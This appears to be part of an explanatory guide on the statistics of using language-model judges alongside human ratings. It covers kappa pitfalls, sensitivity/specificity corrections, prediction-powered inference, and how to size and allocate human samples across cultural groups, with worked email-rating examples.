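Once 100 Nigerian managers have each rated one of the company's 2,000 emails, the company can use their ratings to estimate the managers' opinion, and use the model judge's 2,000 scores only to make that estimate more precise. This is better than using the ratings to check the judge and then relying on its scores, which leaves the human ratings out of the final result. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim describes the first approach as changing the judge's role from substitute to auxiliary.

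### A kappa of 0.7 does not make model scores human

Researchers often report a kappa of about 0.7 on a small sample and then run significance tests on the model's scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how this can fail, using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. On 30 essays per topic, the average score from six models agreed with the average from two trained raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66.

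The judge's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters had also scored all 860 essays, and their scores did not (p = 0.47). The judge had mainly overrated the essays on one topic, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. If the four topics had been four countries, a researcher using only the judge's scores would have reported a cultural difference that was absent from the human ratings.

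Higher agreement does not prevent false findings. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, they were most common at a weighted kappa of 0.80 to 0.90. A likely reason is that a consistent judge's ratings have little random variation, so even a slight bias towards one group becomes statistically significant. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but at 0.81 a test that should give 5% false positives could still give about 37%.

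### Correcting for two kinds of error

For yes-or-no judgements, a team can correct the judge's total if it knows two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable emails that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of unacceptable emails that it rejects. If θ is the true share of acceptable emails, the share p that the judge passes is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

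θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for model judges.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of emails in culture B, where its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.50. The true share of acceptable emails is (0.80 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1), or 67%. Of 1,000 emails, 667 are acceptable and 333 are not. The judge passes 633 of the acceptable emails and 167 of the unacceptable ones, for a total of 800.

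If the team has no ratings from culture B, it may use the error rates from culture A, where sensitivity is also 0.95 but specificity is 0.90. The formula then gives 0.70 / 0.85, or 82%, which is further from the truth than the judge's raw figure of 80%. The corrected figure implies 176 unacceptable emails, about half the actual 333.

The same problem arises when researchers compare models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 13 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

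Testing whether the error rates differ significantly is not enough of a safeguard. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies were almost equal, and Fiedler found no significant difference in the judge's overall quality between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

These errors grow so large because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In culture B the divisor is 0.45, so an error of one point in p becomes an error of 2.2 points in θ. If a judge passes every email, the divisor is zero and the formula is undefined. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a judge meant to find faults in automated transactions flagged none in one batch.

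*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) warns that error rates can also mislead if they come from conveniently chosen items. The agreement figures in *The Culture Within* imply that one judge had a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.95. If that judge passed 40% of the responses about a country, the corrected pass rate would be about 48%. But the agreement check was too small to show whether these error rates hold in any one country.

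### Adding the average human correction

Prediction-powered inference is a method that does not require separate error rates and also works with scores. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average model rating of the emails people did not rate + average of (human rating − model rating) on the emails they did rate

For example, the judge's politeness ratings for 1,900 emails average 3.9 out of 5. On the other 100, the Nigerian managers average 3.1 and the judge averages 3.8. The managers' average is 0.7 points lower, so the estimate for Nigerian managers is 3.9 − 0.7 = 3.2.

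The estimate is unbiased even though the judge is biased. If the judge's average rating over all emails is p and the managers' would be θ, the expected difference between their averages in a random sample is θ − p, and adding this to p gives θ. This holds whatever the size or cause of the judge's errors, although a bad judge makes the estimate less precise.

This method requires the rated emails to be a random sample of all the emails, and the raters to be a random sample of the group. Suppose the team in culture B sends people only the emails that the judge rejected. One in six of those is acceptable, so the human ratings are 17 points higher than the judge's, and the estimate becomes 80% + 17% = 97% instead of 67%. A team that wants to send raters more of the rejected emails can avoid this bias by weighting each rating by the inverse of that email's chance of selection.

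The sample also has to be up to date. If the share of acceptable emails in culture B fell to 50% next month, the judge would pass 72.5%. Subtracting last month's average error of 13.3 points would give 59%, while the formula with sensitivity and specificity would still give 50%, provided the two error rates had not changed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend their correction partly because it remains accurate when the share changes in this way. That is a poor reason to apply one culture's correction to another, because the error rates may differ between cultures.

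When the team has a fresh random sample from every group, prediction-powered inference is more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove this for large samples and any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. Their formulas give these margins for culture B, with 100 human ratings and a very large number of model ratings:

| Method | 95% margin |
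|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 9.2 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 14.8 points |
| Prediction-powered, simple form | 8.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 7.8 points |

Correcting by sensitivity and specificity is worse here than using the human ratings alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a condition that a judge must meet before their correction can be more precise than human ratings alone. A judge that is equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable emails meets it only if it is at least 85% accurate. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies, met the condition.

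The last row of the table multiplies the model's ratings by a weight in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the simple form, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that with the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from human ratings alone. But the team has to estimate the weight from its few human ratings, which adds some error.

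Giving the model ratings full weight can make an estimate less precise. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) reports that this happened with a weight of 1 in an estimate of average dietary intake, while a tuned weight improved precision as much as adding 14% more respondents. The weight should also differ between groups. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) sets a separate weight for each type of question because a model may judge some types well and others poorly, and the same reasoning applies to cultures.

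### How many human ratings the judge can save

Kim proposes a two-stage design, in which the model rates all N items and people rate a random n of them. The number of human ratings to collect depends on R², the share of the variance in human ratings that the model's ratings explain. If a study without a model would need n* human ratings, Kim's variance formula gives

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

To match the precision of 200 human ratings, a team with 2,000 model ratings needs 65 human ratings if R² is 0.70 (2,000 × 0.3 / (10 − 0.7), rounded up) and 182 if R² is 0.10. More model ratings barely help, because the number of human ratings needed never falls below 200 × (1 − R²), which is 60 in the first case and 180 in the second.

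The savings are therefore smallest for the cultures that the model judges least accurately. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a small judge, trained on English data, in three languages. The correlations between its scores and the reference scores give a rough estimate of the savings, assuming that human ratings would behave like the reference scores.

| Language | Correlation | R² | Human ratings to match 200 |
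|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.84 | 0.70 | 65 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.59 | 88 |
| Basque | 0.59 | 0.34 | 136 |

Other studies also find large gaps between languages. In *CulturalRiddles*, kappa between model judges and people ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that judges usually matched people on more than 85% of responses when deciding whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation, but did notably worse in Igbo. A team has little published evidence for guessing R² in languages with few digital resources. Only eight of the 33 papers on multilingual judges in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) drew at least half of their languages from this group.

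R² can be low even when the model judges well. Kim treats the human rating as a gold standard and disagreement among people as noise. When people rate offence or politeness, much of the variance comes from differences between raters, which a judge that sees only the email can't predict. In D3CODE, differences between texts account for about 22% of the variance in individual ratings. A judge that perfectly predicted each text's average harm rating would therefore have an R² of about 0.22, which would only reduce the number of human ratings the team needs from 200 to 160.

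Averaging several people's ratings of each email raises R², but each average requires several ratings. The team should calculate R² from the kind of rating it will collect, single or averaged. An R² based on the average of 20 managers' ratings would make the judge look far more useful than it is for predicting one manager's rating.

The formula also assumes that the human ratings are independent, so they should come from many people. With the rater variance of 0.04 used earlier for yes-or-no answers, ratings from only five managers could never give more information than about 31 independent ratings, however many emails the managers and the model rated.

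Savings can be very small in practice. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) used language models to predict the answers in two large American surveys. For estimating average answers, the best models' predictions helped as much as adding 2.6% more respondents to one survey and 2.8% to the other. Predicting a person's answer from a few background facts is harder than judging an email, but a team should not assume an R² of 0.70 before measuring it.

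### Dividing the human ratings among groups

The best way to divide human ratings among groups depends on whether the team wants one overall average or a separate result for each group. For an overall average, if the groups are equally large and their ratings vary equally, the number of human ratings in each group should be proportional to √(1 − R²). Kim gives an example with two sets of 500 items, one with an R² of 0.8 and the other with 0.3. With the model, 33 human ratings in the first set and 61 in the second, 94 in total, match 200 human ratings without it. Rating the same share of both sets would take about 101, so the saving is small.

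For equally precise results in every group, the number of human ratings per group should be roughly proportional to 1 − R², so more go to groups where the model judge predicts human ratings poorly. The table divides 400 human ratings among four countries, each with 2,000 model ratings. The 95% margins, in brackets, assume that half of the answers in each country are "rude".

| R² in the country | Equal split | Best for the overall average | Equal precision |
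|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 (5.7 points) | 72 (6.6 points) | 52 (7.7 points) |
| 0.5 | 100 (7.1 points) | 93 (7.4 points) | 85 (7.7 points) |
| 0.3 | 100 (8.3 points) | 110 (7.9 points) | 116 (7.7 points) |
| 0.1 | 100 (9.3 points) | 125 (8.3 points) | 147 (7.7 points) |

The margin for the overall average is between 3.8 and 3.9 points in all three columns. A company that wants to know how well its emails do in each country can therefore choose the last column with almost no effect on the overall margin, and it gets a smaller margin where its judge is worst.

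This plan depends on uncertain estimates of R². If a pilot with 30 ratings in one country finds a correlation of 0.55, R² is 0.30, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.58. To match 200 ratings, the team might need from 90 to 190. If it planned for 90 and the true R² was 0.06, those ratings would be equivalent to only about 95. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R² or checking a range of values.

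Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested using a pilot to decide how to allocate the remaining human ratings. They used datasets that people had already rated in full, so they could compare each estimate with the true average. After they reduced the pilot's influence, estimates improved for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on people's preferences between replies. For the question-answering systems, the usual 95% intervals contained the true average only 88–94% of the time when the estimate included the pilot ratings.

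They recommend starting with a simpler method, which a team could use within each country:

1. Sort the emails into ten bins by the judge's score.
2. Have people rate a random sample from each bin, in proportion to its size.
3. Average the human ratings in each bin, and weight each bin by its size.

This method uses the judge only to spread the sample over easy and difficult emails, so the team doesn't need a pilot or an estimated weight. In the main tests by Liu and colleagues, adding the best possible correction to it reduced the average squared error by only another 1–5%.

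*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) recommends keeping most human ratings for the correction rather than using them to train the judge. A team cannot use the same ratings for both purposes.

### Groups that nobody has sampled

If the company now wants to sell in Ghana, where it has no raters, it has no human ratings to put into these formulas. It could instead assume a range of error rates for the judge. For a judge that passes 80% of the emails with a sensitivity of 0.95, any specificity between 0.50 and 0.90 gives a true share between 67% and 82%. But the judge's actual error rates in Ghana may lie outside the assumed range. Chen and colleagues leave the move to new cultural contexts for future work.

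The same gap can exist within a country. If all the Nigerian raters are English-speaking graduates in Lagos, adding model ratings only gives a more precise estimate of what such graduates think.

### A decision procedure

The thresholds in steps 3 and 4 come from Arawjo.

1. If a group has no human ratings, recruit raters or report that the company has no estimate for it.
2. Finish adjusting the judge on separate items before collecting the ratings for the estimate.
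3. Draw emails at random and collect at least 30 ratings in each group, from as many different people as possible. With fewer than 15, don't attempt a correction.
4. Calculate R² separately for each group. If it is below 0.2, use the human ratings alone. At 0.4 or above, the judge is probably worth using. In between, expect only a small gain.
5. Use the lower end of the interval for R² to plan how many more ratings each group needs, and draw those emails at random too.
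6. Combine the human and model ratings within each group, using that group's own correction and weight. Publish the result from human ratings alone beside it. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, check how the team drew the sample before using either.
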